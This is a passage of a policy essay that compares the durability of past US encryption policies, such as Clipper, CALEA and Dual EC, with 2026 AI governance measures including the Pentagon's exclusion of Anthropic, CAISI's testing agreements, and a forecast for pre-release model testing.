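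The suspicion spread to a set of elliptic curves that the NSA had supplied for a standard NIST adopted in 2000. The agency had derived each curve from a long number called a seed and never explained where the seeds came from, so it might have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal version of Claude had found the seeds' origin in under half an hour. People had been searching for a joke phrase because an NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from one, but they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). A backdoor in the curves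 is now much less plausible, though the NSA could have spared NIST years of suspicion by explaining the seeds in 2000.

### The demand for access came back

In October 2014, FBI director James Comey complained in a speech that new iPhones encrypted their contents in a way Apple couldn't undo. He wanted Congress to update CALEA. The following summer, 15 computer scientists, among them Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, responded with much the same case that critics had made against Clipper. President Obama decided that autumn not to seek a law. The FBI took Apple to court over one phone in 2016, and the Justice Department under Trump began asking for what it called "responsible encryption".

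The evidence for the demand was weaker than officials claimed. The FBI said it had been unable to open 7,775 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

In 2024, investigators found that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The hackers had reached some of the records that carriers keep for court-ordered surveillance, so a system built for police had helped foreign spies. That December, an official at CISA, the federal cyber defense agency, told reporters on a call that encryption "is your friend", and CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. An FBI official on the same call also recommended encryption, but specified "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term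 for encryption that a company can undo for a court.

Congress has never made American companies keep such a capability. Britain tried in January 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the feature from British customers. The U.S. government objected and announced in August that Britain had backed down, but by October the press had reported a narrower order covering British users.

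Officials made the demand again after it was defeated, once phones had changed and the people who remembered Clipper had retired. A company that outlasts Hegseth on autonomous weapons may get the same request from a later secretary.

### What the lasting policies had in common

Encryption policies seem more likely to have lasted when they rested on a statute or settled rule, had a permanent office looking after them, were cheap to comply with, and were useful to both the government and the people they applied to.

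| Policy | Statute or settled rule | Permanent office | Cheap to comply with | Useful to both sides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export review and reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, after revisions | Yes | In force since 2000 |
| CALEA | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | In force since 1994 |
| AES | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force since 2001 |
| Key-length limits | Yes | Yes | No | No | Gone by 2000 |
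| Clipper | Yes, but voluntary | Yes | No | No | Few buyers |
| Dual EC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Dropped after 2013 |
| The 1986 policy on sensitive information | No | Yes | No | No | Withdrawn within a year |

The policies that lasted differed from those that failed in cost and usefulness, not in whether they had rules and offices, since nearly every policy on the list had both. Dual EC was cheap and had official backing, but it collapsed once users learned whose interests it served.

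Policies still seem to last longer after their sponsors leave if they are set out in a statute or rule. A new national security adviser could quickly withdraw the 1986 policy, while industry needed most of a decade to get key-length limits removed.

Seven cases are a small sample, and common features are easy to find once the outcomes are known. "Useful to both sides" is also partly another way of saying that nobody fought hard enough to end a policy. CALEA, which phone companies disliked, survived even though it only partly met two of the test's criteria. The test is best for identifying measures that are unlikely to last.

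### Whether CAISI's testing agreements are still running

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration renegotiated both. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the agency took the announcement down within days. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do.

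Nobody appears to have cancelled the agreements. CAISI was still using its access at the end of June, when it tested Anthropic's new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", as Spencer Fane recounts. But in November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) that the office had a new name built around "super intelligence", no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its results, and Congress had begun asking why. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

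Like CAISI, NIST was short of staff when it signed away much of its independence in 1989. CAISI has less protection than NIST had, because no statute assigns its work.

The NSA is also better placed. The June executive order put the security agencies in charge of the classified test for dangerous cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It recommends that independent research centers already working for the Pentagon check the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the companies that get early access. Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, since a published list of dangerous cyber tasks would help attackers. But Dual EC came from an arrangement in which NIST relied on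 the NSA and outsiders could not make it address their concerns.

The government's wider testing framework was finished in August and still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined a separate, public agreement, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. In early December they agreed that each company would have an internal safety monitoring team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Emil Michael is a vice chair of the task force that agreed to these dates,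 so Anthropic now makes safety promises to a body that he helps to run while he keeps its products out of the Pentagon.

### The 2026 measures under the same test

| Measure | Statute or settled rule | Permanent office | Cheap to comply with | Useful to both sides | Closest encryption policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Anthropic under FASCSA | Statute; rehearing request pending | Yes | No, for contractors that code with Claude | No | Key-length limits |
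| "Any lawful use" clause | No, a department memorandum | Yes | Yes, for suppliers without limits of their own | Partly | The 1986 policy, but cheaper |
| Conditions of 30 June | No, a letter | Yes | Partly | Yes | The 1996 key-recovery offer |
| CAISI's testing agreements | No, voluntary contracts | Barely | Yes | Yes | The export review, before it had a rule |

The exclusion has the best legal footing of the four but does worst on cost and usefulness. FASCSA requires the head of an agency to review such decisions every year, so Hegseth or a successor will have regular chances to drop it. The reading of the law that the D.C. Circuit adopted in September may last longer, because the power it gives costs nothing until someone uses it. If the full court leaves that reading alone, any later secretary can treat a supplier's openly declared limits as a supply chain risk, whatever happens to Anthropic.

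The "any lawful use" clause seems more durable than most requirements set by memorandum, because suppliers other than Anthropic have mostly accepted it and each signed contract keeps the term even if the memorandum is withdrawn. But a new secretary could withdraw the requirement in a day, and OpenAI has already negotiated language that modifies it. It would be much harder to remove if the Pentagon wrote it into its purchasing regulations or Congress put it into an annual defense bill.

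The promises Anthropic made to get its models back on 30 June are vague. Axios reported that Lutnick's letter four days earlier mentioned "protocols and standards and releases" without explaining them, and neither letter gives a test for when the company has done enough. Encryption exporters had a review with a 30-day limit, so they knew when they could ship. Anthropic's arrangement looks more like the 1996 key-recovery scheme, in which companies made promises in return for a temporary favor. That scheme was over in two years.

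CAISI's agreements cost little and are useful to both sides, the two features that separated the encryption policies that lasted from those that failed. A developer gets free expert testing and some protection from blame if a model later causes harm, and the government sees models before the public does. But the agreements lack the two features that would protect them from a hostile or careless official.

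### A conditional forecast

Whether pre-release testing lasts depends mainly on whether a rule or law establishes it. If by the end of 2027 Commerce publishes a rule that specifies the tests and how long officials have to answer, or Congress gives the job to a named office, the government will probably still be testing the leading American models at the end of 2030, with a chance of perhaps four in five. Without either, the chance is more like two in five, because testing would depend on each president's interest and each company's goodwill. The fifth prediction, that the government will publish such a standard by the end of 2027, looks unlikely while the August framework stays secret, with a chance of about one in four. Weighting the two cases gives an overall chance of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 that testing will still be running at the end of 2030.

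The exclusion of Anthropic will probably last through 2027 if the full D.C. Circuit refuses to rehear the case, but it is unlikely to outlive this administration by more than a year. If the court strikes down the exclusion, the clause will still have most of the same effect inside the Pentagon for as long as Hegseth's policy stands.

The conditions of 30 June will probably be replaced. If Commerce adopts a general rule, Anthropic's promises will become redundant. If it doesn't, they will matter only until the next dispute, when Lutnick or his successor can cite them as a reason to restore the license requirement.

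A serious AI accident could change this pattern. The public never blamed such an accident on a particular encryption product, so the encryption cases can't show how long a low-burden, voluntary arrangement would last after a model has clearly hurt many people.
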